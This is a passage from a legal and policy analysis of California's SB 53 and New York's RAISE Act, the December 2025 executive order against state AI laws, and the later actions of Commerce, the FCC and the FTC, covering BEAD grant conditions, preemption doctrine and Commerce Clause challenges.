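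How a developer builds successive versions of a model can also determine whether any of them exceeds the compute threshold. Suppose a base model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, and the developer improves it through three rounds of reinforcement learning of 1.5 × 10^25 each. If each round starts from the previous version, the totals are 7.5, 9 and 10.5 × 10^25, and the third version is a frontier model. If each round starts from the original base model, all three versions total 7.5 × 10^25 and none qualifies. A developer might choose either method for purely technical reasons.

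Distillation could create a larger gap. Both statutes count the compute used "to train" a model, but neither mentions the compute that a larger model uses to generate the training data. New York's original bill would have covered many distilled models, so aligning the RAISE Act with California's law weakened its coverage of efficiently trained models.

State agencies can't change the threshold themselves; in either state, the legislature would have to pass a bill. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether the legislature should update the definitions. From 2028, New York's office may recommend changes in its own annual report. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), California bills ordinarily take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to speed them up. A lower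 threshold passed in 2027 would therefore normally apply from 2028.

SB 53 directs the department to favor simple definitions that developers can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify. A threshold of 10^25, which Anthropic recommends, would meet these criteria about as well as the present one, though the same improvements in training would eventually weaken it too. Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning begins. It comes closer to measuring what a model has learned, and researchers can use it to forecast a model's strength. But it leaves out everything the model gains from reinforcement learning, and outsiders could seldom check it because laboratories rarely publish it.

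California may rely less on the threshold. In November 2026 Newsom's administration proposed baseline standards for all AI developers and wider incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Congress could also influence which developers California covers without preempting SB 53, because the Department of Technology must align its recommendations for any new definition with one in federal law or regulation, as far as the act's purposes allow.

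## The executive order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025, nine days after Scalise gave up on using the defence bill, President Trump signed an order telling his officials to act against state AI laws without waiting for Congress. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has nine sections and runs to just under 1,400 words. The first two sections set out the aims, the next six contain the instructions, and the last contains standard legal provisions.

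| Section | Official in charge | Deadline | Authority cited | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | 10 January 2026 | None | Set up the AI Litigation Task Force |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | 11 March 2026 | 47 U.S.C. 902(b), on telecommunications policy | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws |
| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce | 11 March 2026 | 47 U.S.C. 1702(e)–(f), on BEAD | Issue a notice denying some broadband money to states on the list |
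| 5(b) | Heads of all agencies | None | None | Review whether other grants can carry similar conditions |
| 6 | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after the list appears | None | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard |
| 7 | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 11 March 2026 | 15 U.S.C. 45, on unfair and deceptive practices | Issue a policy statement on state laws that alter truthful outputs |
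| 8 | The president's AI and science advisers | None | None | Draft a federal law that preempts state ones |

### The stated policy

Trump justified the order by arguing that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, that some state laws make companies "embed ideological bias" in their models, and that some regulate business beyond the state's borders. The only law he named was Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which covers AI systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job or health care. He wrote that it might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. Brianna Titone, a Colorado legislator who sponsored the law, replied in Governing's *States Plan to Continue Regulating AI, Despite Trump's Order* (2025) that models already produce plenty of false output, and that this is probably why they discriminate.

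The order states that US policy is to sustain and enhance the country's dominance in AI "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework". Officials were to measure state laws against that policy, although no such framework existed. Read strictly, the policy conflicts with any state AI law because it calls for a single national framework, but under a looser reading there is no conflict until Congress passes one. This gave officials wide discretion in choosing which laws to target. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, who was proposing his own rules on parental controls, privacy and data centers, told reporters that his bills were consistent with the order even on a very broad reading.

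### Lawsuits and a list of "onerous" laws

Trump gave the task force the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflict with this policy. He suggested arguing that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it. The Attorney General, Pam Bondi, could also sue over any law that was "otherwise unlawful" in her judgment. These provisions gave the Justice Department no new legal arguments. Bullock expected the task force to find few laws it could challenge as preempted by federal regulations. Companies could have challenged such laws themselves, and he knew of no company that had sued over the best-known ones.

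The Justice Department could still sue states on weak legal grounds. In April 2025 Trump issued a similar order against state climate policies (Northey and Clark, 2025, *Trump goes to war with states over AI*). The department then sued Vermont and New York over laws that make energy companies help pay for adapting to climate change. It also sued Hawaii and Michigan to deter them from suing oil and gas companies. All these cases were still pending when Trump signed the AI order.

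Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws. It was to identify "onerous" laws that conflict with the policy, as well as laws to refer to the task force. He had to include at least two kinds:

- laws that require AI models "to alter their truthful outputs";
- laws that may compel developers or deployers to disclose or report information in a way that would violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech, or another part of the Constitution.

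Lutnick could also name state laws that promote innovation. The list is only the department's opinion, so he needed little legal authority to publish it. But it mattered because the task force could choose laws to challenge from it, states on it stood to lose grants, and the FCC's deadline would start only once it was published.

### Conditions on grants

Lutnick also had to issue a notice about the money remaining in BEAD, the federal broadband programme that Senator Cruz had tried to use in June. The notice had to make states with "onerous" laws on the list ineligible for non-deployment funds, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". These funds are what a state has left after paying to build its networks, and Bullock puts the national total at more than $21 billion. Cruz's final text had put a state's money at risk only if the state accepted part of a new $500 million. Under the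 order, a state could lose money that the federal government had already allotted to it, based on a condition that Congress had not voted for.

The notice also had to describe how differing state AI rules threaten broadband networks and the AI services that rely on them. Trump probably required this because a court would look for a connection between a broadband grant and a state's AI laws.

The instruction on other grants was vaguer but potentially covered far more money. The AI Action Plan in July had singled out AI-related funding, whereas the order covered every discretionary grant programme. Agencies had to decide whether they could make grants conditional on a state not passing a conflicting AI law or, if it already had one, signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant ran. Federal grants to state and local governments come to about a trillion dollars a year, and more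 than a quarter of that is discretionary, according to *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025). Bullock could not say how much of the discretionary money an agency could lawfully withhold, because that depends on the statute behind each grant.

Such an agreement would make most of SB 53 unenforceable without repealing it, because California's attorney general could no longer seek fines. Employees could presumably still sue over retaliation.

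Bullock thought the grant conditions were the part of the order most likely to change what states do, because a legal fight could hold up their money for years even if they eventually won. But he expected the pressure to fall mainly on conservative states with small budgets and large rural populations. He quoted Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who had written during the summer's debate that California and New York "can afford to take a pass".

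### The two commissions and the draft law

Trump told FCC chairman Brendan Carr to open a proceeding on whether the FCC should override conflicting state laws with a national disclosure rule for AI models. Bullock presumes that the targets were laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The FCC appears to lack the authority to set such a rule, and the order cites no statute that would grant it. Bullock suggests that the FCC might instead be meant to propose a standard for Congress to enact. That would solve the legal problem, but Trump would still need the votes in Congress that he had just failed to get.

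The FTC had to issue a policy statement explaining when the federal ban on deceiving customers would preempt state laws like Colorado's. The argument was that if a state makes a developer change a truthful answer into a false one, the developer cannot obey the state law without breaking the federal one, so the state law is preempted. A policy statement cannot itself preempt anything, but companies and the Justice Department could cite it in court. Bullock believed this preemption argument was new. Under President Biden, the commission had used the same statute to reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that selling a racially biased algorithm could be unfair or deceptive.

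This theory does not threaten SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither regulates what a developer's models may say. Both prohibit developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, and it is hard to argue that such a ban forces them to deceive anyone.

Finally, David Sacks, the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, were to draft a law that would preempt conflicting state laws. They could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on four subjects:

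- child safety;
- "AI compute and data center infrastructure", apart from general reforms to permits;
- the state government's own purchase and use of AI;
- "other topics as shall be determined".

The order gave Sacks a part in nearly all of this work by making him one of the people to consult about lawsuits, the Commerce list, discretionary grants and both commissions' proceedings.

### What changed after the leak

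A six-page draft titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy" had leaked on 19 November, while Republicans were still trying to add preemption to the defence bill. Macias (2025) reported in *Trump administration eyes sweeping federal power over AI, draft order shows* that it was marked "Deliberative / Predecisional / Draft", a label officials put on working papers that nobody has approved. The signed order's gentler title uses the phrase "national policy framework", which Bullock regards as a euphemism chosen because voters like the idea of a federal AI policy much more than the idea of stopping states from having their own.

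The draft's opening section, transcribed in the LessWrong post *Rumored Trump EO*, called SB 53 a "complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law" based on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk. It blamed such laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", meaning companies that talk up the dangers of AI to win rules that hold back their competitors. The signed order contains none of this. Bullock was relieved, since the AI Action Plan had treated such dangers as real. He had thought it "virtually certain" that officials would target SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but now considered it "merely probable".

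Two smaller edits also helped the states a little. The draft told the Commerce Department to list state laws that conflicted with the policy in the draft's opening section. That section criticised SB 53, so the department would have found it hard to leave the act out. The signed order refers instead to the single sentence on national dominance. It also requires a law to be "onerous" before a state loses broadband money. California could argue that SB 53 is not onerous because, as Bullock notes, every frontier developer already writes and publishes the kind of safety protocols it requires.

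But the instructions that mattered most to frontier laws hardly changed. The signed order dropped the draft's criticism of SB 53 for requiring "disclosure and reporting". It kept the draft's wording on laws that compel companies to "disclose or report information" and its request for a federal "reporting and disclosure standard", both of which could still be used against SB 53.

The four exemptions were new, and they drew the most attention. Child-safety groups had helped to defeat the moratorium in July, and the draft had not mentioned children. But the exemptions limit only what Sacks and Kratsios could propose to Congress. The order does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law, or an agency from withholding a grant because of one. At the signing, Sacks promised that the administration would not push back on "kids safety", according to *Trump Signs Executive Order To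 Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025). Bullock doubts that a general promise would hold, because states could recast many of the laws the White House dislikes as protections for children.

### Which words could reach the frontier laws

The clause on compelled disclosure fits SB 53 and the RAISE Act best. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) gave both as examples of laws that officials might target under it. Both laws require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, and a company could argue that this forces it to speak on a disputed subject. The clause covers only disclosure requirements that would be unconstitutional, but the Commerce Department would be the first to decide which ones are. A state could lose its broadband money because of the department's opinion, and would then have to sue to get it back.

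The interstate commerce complaint could also apply to both laws. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Governing that a state which regulates how companies train, evaluate and deploy models in effect sets the rule for the whole country, because companies cannot afford to build a different version for each state. This worry is reasonable for a law that changes how a model behaves, but weaker for SB 53, since a developer can publish a safety plan for California without changing the product it sells in Ohio. Bullock thought both laws would probably survive a challenge on these grounds.

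No exemption clearly protects either law. Both concern mass casualties and enormous financial losses, so neither is a child-safety law in any ordinary sense. Neither regulates what the state government buys. The exemption that mentions "AI compute" is about the physical infrastructure of data centers, while SB 53 uses a compute threshold only to decide which models it covers. Sacks and Kratsios could have added frontier safety under "other topics", but that exemption would have limited only their own proposal.

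### First reactions

At the signing, Trump said AI companies needed "a central source of approval" and could not be expected to go to "California, New York and various other places", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. Sacks said state legislatures were considering more than 1,000 AI bills and had passed over 100, with a quarter of the bills in California, New York and Illinois. The final order had dropped the 1,000 figure, but it reappeared in the White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In the fact sheet, the White House complained of a patchwork of "rules, disclosures, and reporting requirements" and accused California and Colorado of considering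 rules that would make AI companies censor outputs and insert "left-wing ideology". That description does not fit SB 53.

Governor Newsom said Trump and Sacks "aren't making policy" but "running a con", according to KQED's *Trump's AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates*. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, promised to see the administration in court if it tried to enforce the order, Axios reported in *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025).

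Some Republican governors also objected. DeSantis wrote that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt" state legislation, though Congress could. KSL's *Some Utah Republicans push back on Trump's order on AI regulation* reported that Spencer Cox of Utah wanted a different order, one "focused on human flourishing" that would leave states free to protect children and families. Senator Blackburn, who had defeated the moratorium in July, instead offered to work with Trump on the federal framework.

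OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment about the order, according to *Trump signs order to block states from enforcing own AI rules*. Bloomberg Government described the order as the result of months of lobbying by OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations* (2025) praised Trump but added that Congress had to act to make a national policy permanent. A later president can revoke an executive order.

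Adam Billen of Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns on child safety and AI risks, predicted in Michigan Public's *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* (2025) that the order would frighten states out of legislating even if courts threw out all of it. Scott Babwah Brennen of New York University's Center on Technology Policy thought it might also hurt the industry. He told Governing that research suggests uncertainty about the rules harms innovation more than complicated rules do, and nobody yet knew which state laws would survive.

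### New York signs anyway

Governor Kathy Hochul was the first to test Billen's prediction on a frontier law when she signed the RAISE Act on 19 December, despite the executive order. In November she had accused the White House of trying to "shield big corporations" from basic steps to prevent harm.

Hochul first proposed replacing the bill's entire text with California's wording, and legislators then negotiated some stronger terms back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The order does not seem to have caused the move toward California's wording. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that technology lobbyists had pressed for California's text, arguing that companies need uniform state laws. Hochul answered the complaint about a patchwork of state laws by saying that the two states now had "a unified benchmark"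 while the federal government lagged behind.

The order did not prevent a governor from signing a bill, and the deadline for creating the task force was still three weeks away. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, therefore overstated what had happened when he said that he and his allies had defeated Trump's attempt to stop it "through executive action". Hochul had shown only that the threat of lawsuits and lost grants was not enough to deter a large Democratic state. Once she signed, federal agencies might require New York to promise not to enforce the RAISE Act as a condition of receiving a grant. The amended act takes effect only in January 2027, so the state would have given up nothing by making that promise for a grant that ended before then.

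## Broadband money and federal agencies as levers, 2026

The December 2025 order gave federal agencies several assignments that needed neither a vote in Congress nor a lawsuit. The most concrete was to deny leftover broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to announce how it would do this, but missed the deadline and apparently still had not announced the condition by early December 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has proposed but not adopted the policy statement called for in the order, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) does not seem to have begun its proceeding.

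### How BEAD grants work

Congress created BEAD in 2021 to bring fast internet to homes and businesses that lacked it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the Commerce Department, runs the programme but has little say over how much each state gets. The statute sets each state's allotment by formula, as McGrail (2026) explains in *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*. The formula uses the state's share of the country's poorly served locations and adds money for places that are expensive to reach. Each state needs NTIA's approval for its spending plans. If a state does not use its full allotment by the deadline, NTIA "shall reallocate" the rest to other states under the same formula.

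Most of the money was meant for building networks. States may also spend it on mapping, wiring apartment buildings, connecting institutions such as libraries, and helping people get devices and go online. The statute's list of permitted uses ends with "any use determined necessary" by the head of NTIA "to facilitate the goals of the Program".

Under President Biden, NTIA preferred fiber-optic cable, which is fast but expensive to lay across open country, and imposed labor and climate requirements. In June 2025 the agency dropped those rules and let wireless and satellite companies compete on price. It cancelled the final plans it had approved for Louisiana, Delaware and Nevada, made every state take new bids, and withdrew its approval for non-deployment projects such as digital literacy classes.

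Suppose a state has $1 billion and 100,000 locations to connect. Fiber at $8,000 a location would cost $800 million and leave $200 million. If half the locations went instead to satellite or wireless companies at $2,000 each, the total would fall to $500 million, leaving half the money. Real bids varied far more, but the national result was similar, with about $21 billion of the $42.45 billion left over.

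Arielle Roth, the head of NTIA, has called this money "savings". Four House Democrats objected in a June letter published by Rep. McClain Delaney's office (2026), arguing that the funds are state allotments, not "discretionary federal reserves". If they are right, withholding California's share would not save the Treasury anything, because NTIA would have to give the money to other states. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in February that returning the money to the Treasury "is not the plan" and promised to follow the statute exactly.

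### What California and New York could lose

In 2023 NTIA allotted about $1.86 billion to California and $665 million to New York. The order threatens only what remains after each state has paid for its networks, which depends on the bids it accepted. Nationally, a little under half of the money is left over. If the same share is left in each state, California could lose about $920 million and New York about $330 million.

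| State | BEAD allotment | Leftover money at risk | Annual state budget | Share of one year's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1.86 billion | About $920 million, at the national proportion | About $320 billion | 0.3% |
| New York | $665 million | About $330 million, at the national proportion | About $254 billion | 0.1% |
| West Virginia | $1.21 billion | About $570 million, from McGrail's estimate | $20.4 billion | 2.8% |

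California's entire BEAD allotment is a one-time grant equal to about 0.6% of one year's state budget. The legislature could reasonably decide that keeping SB 53 was worth losing that money. But the loss would fall on particular people, such as rural residents who need help getting online, and their representatives might disagree.

West Virginia, which has no frontier AI law, has far more to lose relative to its budget, which fits Bullock's prediction that the pressure would fall mainly on smaller, conservative states. But California is the most likely state to appear on any Commerce list because it has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

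### Whether the BEAD statute allows the condition

The order cites two subsections of the BEAD statute, 47 U.S.C. § 1702(e) and (f). Subsection (e) lets NTIA approve a state's plan only if "the use of funds proposed" is in the public interest and serves the purposes of the act. Subsection (f) lists the permitted uses, the last of which is open-ended.

The administration has not yet had to defend its reading in court, but McGrail, a critic of the order who works for the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, says it would likely argue that Congress wanted people to use the networks it paid for as well as have access to them. AI applications need fast connections and give people a reason to subscribe. Under this argument, a state that burdens AI development makes the networks less valuable, and NTIA may consider that when deciding whether giving the state more money serves the public interest.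 Roth hinted at this argument in June when she told a House subcommittee that broadband and AI have a "symbiotic relationship" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026).

This reading is most plausible for the open-ended category, since Congress expressly let NTIA's head decide which extra uses are necessary. If a state asked for money to run AI-assisted medical consultations while its own law made them nearly impossible, NTIA could sensibly refuse to fund that particular project because it would not work. The order goes much further and bars the state from all non-deployment money, including money for maps and laptops.

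McGrail's main objection rests on the words "the use of funds proposed". He argues that NTIA must therefore judge what a state wants to buy with the grant, which does not include its AI laws. He adds that Congress's formula would mean little if NTIA could refuse a state its allotment for reasons of general policy. He also sees no natural limit to the administration's argument, since NTIA could equally withhold money from states that strictly regulate cryptocurrency trading, which also needs fast internet.

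The argument about the formula is a little weaker than the others. McGrail himself describes the $21 billion as a pool outside the formula allotments, and the administration could argue that Congress's formula no longer protects it. But that would be hard to defend, because the reallocation rule sends unused money to other states by formula and does not let NTIA choose among them based on their laws.

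If a court found the text unclear, two further principles would help the states. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims power over a matter of "vast economic and political significance". The Supreme Court developed the doctrine mainly for regulations, and whether it applies to grants is less settled. Courts also require clear language from Congress before they find that a federal law displaces traditional state powers or attaches conditions to a grant. The BEAD statute never mentions AI, so it probably would not meet any of these requirements.

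### The constitutional limits on spending conditions

Congress can use grants to get states to adopt policies it might not be able to order directly. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that withheld 5% of highway money from states where people under 21 could buy alcohol, including South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer. The Court accepted the condition because young people were driving across state lines to drink, which connected the drinking age to the safety of the roads the grants paid for.

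The Court said in *Dole* that a condition on federal funding must serve the general welfare, be clear, relate to the purpose of the spending and not require the state to do anything unconstitutional. It also said that financial pressure could at some point become compulsion. McGrail expects the BEAD condition to meet the general welfare requirement and not to require anything unconstitutional, so the open questions are whether it is clear, whether it relates to the programme's purpose and whether it is coercive.

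The requirement of clarity comes from *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981). Residents of a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities relied on a "bill of rights" in a federal grant statute, which referred to treatment in the least restrictive setting. The Court held that accepting the grant did not oblige Pennsylvania to provide this, because Congress had not stated the condition "unambiguously". A grant resembles a contract, and a state cannot knowingly accept terms it cannot identify. For the same reason, the federal government may not surprise states with new terms after they have accepted a grant.

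The administration's best answer is that Commerce would publish the AI condition before any state took the leftover money, so states would have warning and could decline. This would be a good answer if Congress had written the condition or clearly let NTIA write it, but an agency notice cannot supply authority that the statute lacks. States also joined BEAD years before the order, and NTIA had already approved many of their non-deployment projects when it withdrew its approval in 2025. California could fairly describe the AI condition as a new term added to a program it had already joined.

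Whether the condition relates to the programme's purpose is a closer question, though courts have seldom struck down a condition for being unrelated. The administration can point to the same link between AI and demand for broadband. That link is especially weak for SB 53, because it holds only if requiring a San Francisco laboratory to publish a safety framework makes AI products worse or scarcer, and this in turn discourages people in rural areas from subscribing to broadband. McGrail thinks this issue will rarely decide a case by itself, because a judge who accepts the link when reading the statute will probably accept it here too.

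The administration has the stronger position on coercion. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), states that refused to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poor people, risked losing all their existing Medicaid money, which was more than 10% of an average state's budget. The Court called that "a gun to the head". The highway money in *Dole* was less than 0.5% of South Dakota's budget. California's estimated loss of 0.3% is close to the share in *Dole*, and even West Virginia's 2.8% is far below the level in *NFIB*. The threat to California and New York is probably too small to be unconstitutional coercion, and its small size also makes it unlikely to change their policy.

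### Getting a court to hear the case

A state with a good argument might still have trouble getting a ruling on it. The BEAD statute exempts NTIA's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people ordinarily use to challenge agencies. Disputes go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must uphold a decision unless it involved corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. The administration could argue that misreading the statute is not misconduct of that kind.

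States could reply that a decision Congress never authorised is not a decision "under this section", so the restriction does not apply. But McGrail notes that in *NRC v. Texas* (2025) the Supreme Court described such challenges as very narrow and refused to allow one where Congress had provided another route. Judges are more reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims. California might therefore do better to argue that Congress never gave it clear notice, as *Pennhurst* requires, than that NTIA misread subsection (e), even though both arguments rest on the same omission from the statute.

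The day before the March deadline, House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) made a different argument in a letter to Roth, calling any withholding over AI laws "a clear impoundment". An impoundment is a refusal by the executive to spend money that Congress has appropriated, so the term fits best if NTIA keeps the money. If NTIA gave California's share to other states, the better complaint would be that it had broken the formula.

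### The missing list and funding notice

A few days before the March deadline, NTIA said it was "taking additional time" to review public comments on how states should use the leftover funds, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026). The deadline passed without the notice. In April Lutnick told senators he expected a plan for the money "over the next two months". At the end of June Roth promised guidance "this summer" and said there was "no final decision" on the AI condition.

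Representative Doris Matsui of California told Roth that her state should not have to choose between its AI laws and money to connect underserved communities. Another California Democrat, Nanette Barragán, asked whether politics explained why California and Illinois were the only states still without approval for their main network plans. Roth denied that they faced a different standard. NTIA had approved both plans by late September, so there is no sign that SB 53 cost California any construction money.

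At the start of September, NTIA announced that it would use part of the leftover money for another round of network building in places that earlier rounds had missed. It said it would address other uses in later guidance but gave no date. Six senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, then pressed NTIA to release that guidance. Roll Call reported that, as of 29 September, the department had repeatedly set and missed deadlines, and the AI notice had not appeared either. Keith (2026) reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* that states were still waiting the next day.

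The list of "onerous" state laws, due the same day, also seems not to have been published. Some machine-written web pages describe a list published in March that named SB 53, but reports by journalists and law firms contradict them. Publication in March would also have required the FCC to open its proceeding within 90 days, by about 9 June, and the FCC does not appear to have done so. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reviewed a year of federal attempts to override state AI laws. It listed the order, a White House legislative framework and a proposed FTC statement as the main ones, and did not mention a Commerce list or a BEAD notice.

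The delay has held up non-deployment money for states that have never regulated AI as long as it has for California, which helps explain why Republicans complained too. Each new round of network building also shrinks the sum Commerce could later threaten to withhold. But states have nothing definite to challenge in court while the condition is unpublished, and the prospect of losing broadband funds still worried legislators in some states, including Missouri.

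### The FCC and *Mozilla v. FCC*

FCC chairman Brendan Carr told a Senate committee on 17 December 2025 that the commission would open the proceeding the order requested on a national disclosure standard for AI models. He added, "We're open-minded on where that goes," according to FedScoop's *Brendan Carr says FCC will be ‘open-minded’ on Trump order* (2025). Commissioner Anna Gomez said at the same hearing that without a comprehensive federal framework "there is nothing for the FCC to preempt".

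The next day, state attorneys general sent the FCC an objection to its earlier inquiries. They pointed out that the commission had never before suggested that its jurisdiction covered state oversight of "decisions made by software", according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*.

The leading case on whether an agency can preempt state law on a subject it has no power to regulate concerns net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block or slow lawful websites. In 2015 the FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service, which it can regulate heavily, and adopted net neutrality rules. A new majority later reclassified broadband as an information service, over which the commission has much less power, repealed most of the rules, and forbade states from adopting their own. Mozilla, several states and other groups challenged the change.

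In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. let most of the repeal stand but struck down the ban on state rules. The court held that where the FCC has no authority to regulate, "it equally lacks the power to preempt state law". The FCC had given up its strongest source of power over broadband, and with it the basis for overriding state rules. The commission argued that its decision to regulate broadband lightly was itself a federal policy that states had to respect. The court answered that such a policy has to come from a statute, because an agency has only the powers that Congress gives it.

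The rule has two limits. Congress can expressly authorize an agency to set aside state laws, as it did for state barriers to telecommunications service. The court also left open the possibility that a particular state rule might conflict with something the FCC had validly done. Neither limit helps the FCC much with frontier AI. Before its standard could displace those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the FCC would have to show that Congress let it regulate what AI developers disclose. It could not avoid this step by declaring a federal policy of having no standard.

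California and New York have already benefited from this kind of reasoning. In 2022 a federal appeals court let California enforce its own net neutrality law, and in 2024 another let New York require internet companies to offer cheap plans to poor households. In each case the companies had argued that the FCC's choice to regulate lightly barred states from imposing their own rules.

The FCC is much bolder where it has a firmer claim to authority. In October 2026 it was circulating an order to override California's rules on how phone companies retire old copper lines, after AT&T asked for one (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Circulating Order to Preempt California Copper Retirement Rules*). Telephone networks are the FCC's traditional subject, and the contrast suggests that doubts about its power over AI have made it more cautious about overriding state AI laws.

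### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC had the same March deadline as Commerce and missed it by nearly four months. On 1 July it voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July, with comments due by the end of the month. Broadband Breakfast still described it as proposed on 29 November. Some web pages wrongly date a finished statement to 11 March.

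The FTC's draft policy statement starts from the claim that AI companies have told customers, directly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate answers. A company that secretly trains a model to pursue some other aim, such as correcting what it regards as historical injustices, would be deceiving its customers. Mistakes caused by the limits of the technology would not count as deception. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a company could protect itself by telling users what the model is designed to do, but a sentence buried in the terms of service might not be enough.

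Obeying a state law would not excuse a company. The FTC (2026) used Colorado's AI Act as its example in the announcement and called such a law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado had replaced the act with a milder version in May, but the FTC was concerned that companies might still be liable when customers use their products in discriminatory ways. A developer might then adjust its model's answers to reduce that risk.

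The FTC has a better starting point than the FCC because Congress gave it power over deceptive business practices, including those of AI companies, so *Mozilla* does not defeat its preemption theory. The difficulty is finding a real conflict between state and federal law. If a company can change its model's answers to satisfy Colorado and tell its users so, it can obey both governments. Arnold & Porter notes that the draft leaves unclear whether a plain statement that outputs comply with anti-discrimination law would be enough. A court would have to decide whether any state law required deception.

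Among the draft's opponents, the digital rights group EFF (2026) told the FTC that the agency had no power to preempt state AI laws that Congress had left alone. EFF also argued that the draft would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. The FTC would probably reply that it is policing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect.

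Most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act concerns transparency and risk management, and Arnold & Porter thinks state laws of that kind can arguably coexist with honest disclosure to users. The firm adds that the FTC could use the looser test for preemption and argue that a state law obstructs federal policy by encouraging companies to distort their models' answers. Against a frontier law, that argument would have to rely on the developer's safety framework. For example, a developer could promise in its framework to stop its model from helping anyone make a biological weapon, then train the model to give subtly wrong answers about dangerous viruses without telling users. The FTC might call that deceptive. But neither state requires this method, and the developer could keep its promise by training the model to refuse openly.

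## Challenging the state laws in court

No developer, trade association or federal agency appears to have sued to block SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026. California has sued OpenAI, but that suit does not seek to block either law. A challenger could argue that the laws burden interstate commerce, conflict with federal law or force companies to speak. Companies have made all of these arguments against other state laws, and in 2026 the Justice Department twice sided with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

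### Interstate commerce

A challenger is most likely to win under the dormant Commerce Clause if a state favors its own businesses. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a New Jersey ban on importing other states' waste, because New Jersey's own waste was no less harmful. SB 53 treats a developer in Texas the same as one in San Francisco, and since so many leading developers are in California, Californian companies bear much of the burden. The RAISE Act exempts in-state academic research. A university elsewhere could object to that exemption, but none can afford to train a model large enough for the act to cover.

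AI companies have a more serious complaint about the laws' reach. A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so a California rule about that model in effect governs the developer's work in every other state. Before 2023, a company could have relied on a 1989 Supreme Court case about beer prices, which said that a state may not control commerce wholly outside its borders, even if that commerce affects people inside them.

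*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) greatly weakened this argument. California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in pens too small to turn around in. California imports almost all its pork, so farmers in other states had to rebuild their barns or stop selling in California. The producers argued that the ban's effects in other states were enough to make it unconstitutional, even though they did not claim that it discriminated against them. All nine justices rejected that argument. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the beer case and others like it involved states trying to gain an advantage at their neighbors' expense, and that many ordinary state laws change how people behave elsewhere.

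The Court left room to challenge a law that directly regulates dealings with no connection to the state. A company that trains and uses its model only in Texas might therefore win a challenge to SB 53, which has no territorial limit. But a judge could exempt that company and leave the act in force for developers with customers or staff in California.

Laws that treat everyone alike can still fail a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state so that buyers would know the high-quality fruit came from Arizona. The grower already packed them across the border in California and would have had to spend about $200,000 on a new plant. The Supreme Court held that a judge should uphold an even-handed law unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. It ruled that Arizona's interest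 in promoting its growers did not justify the expense.

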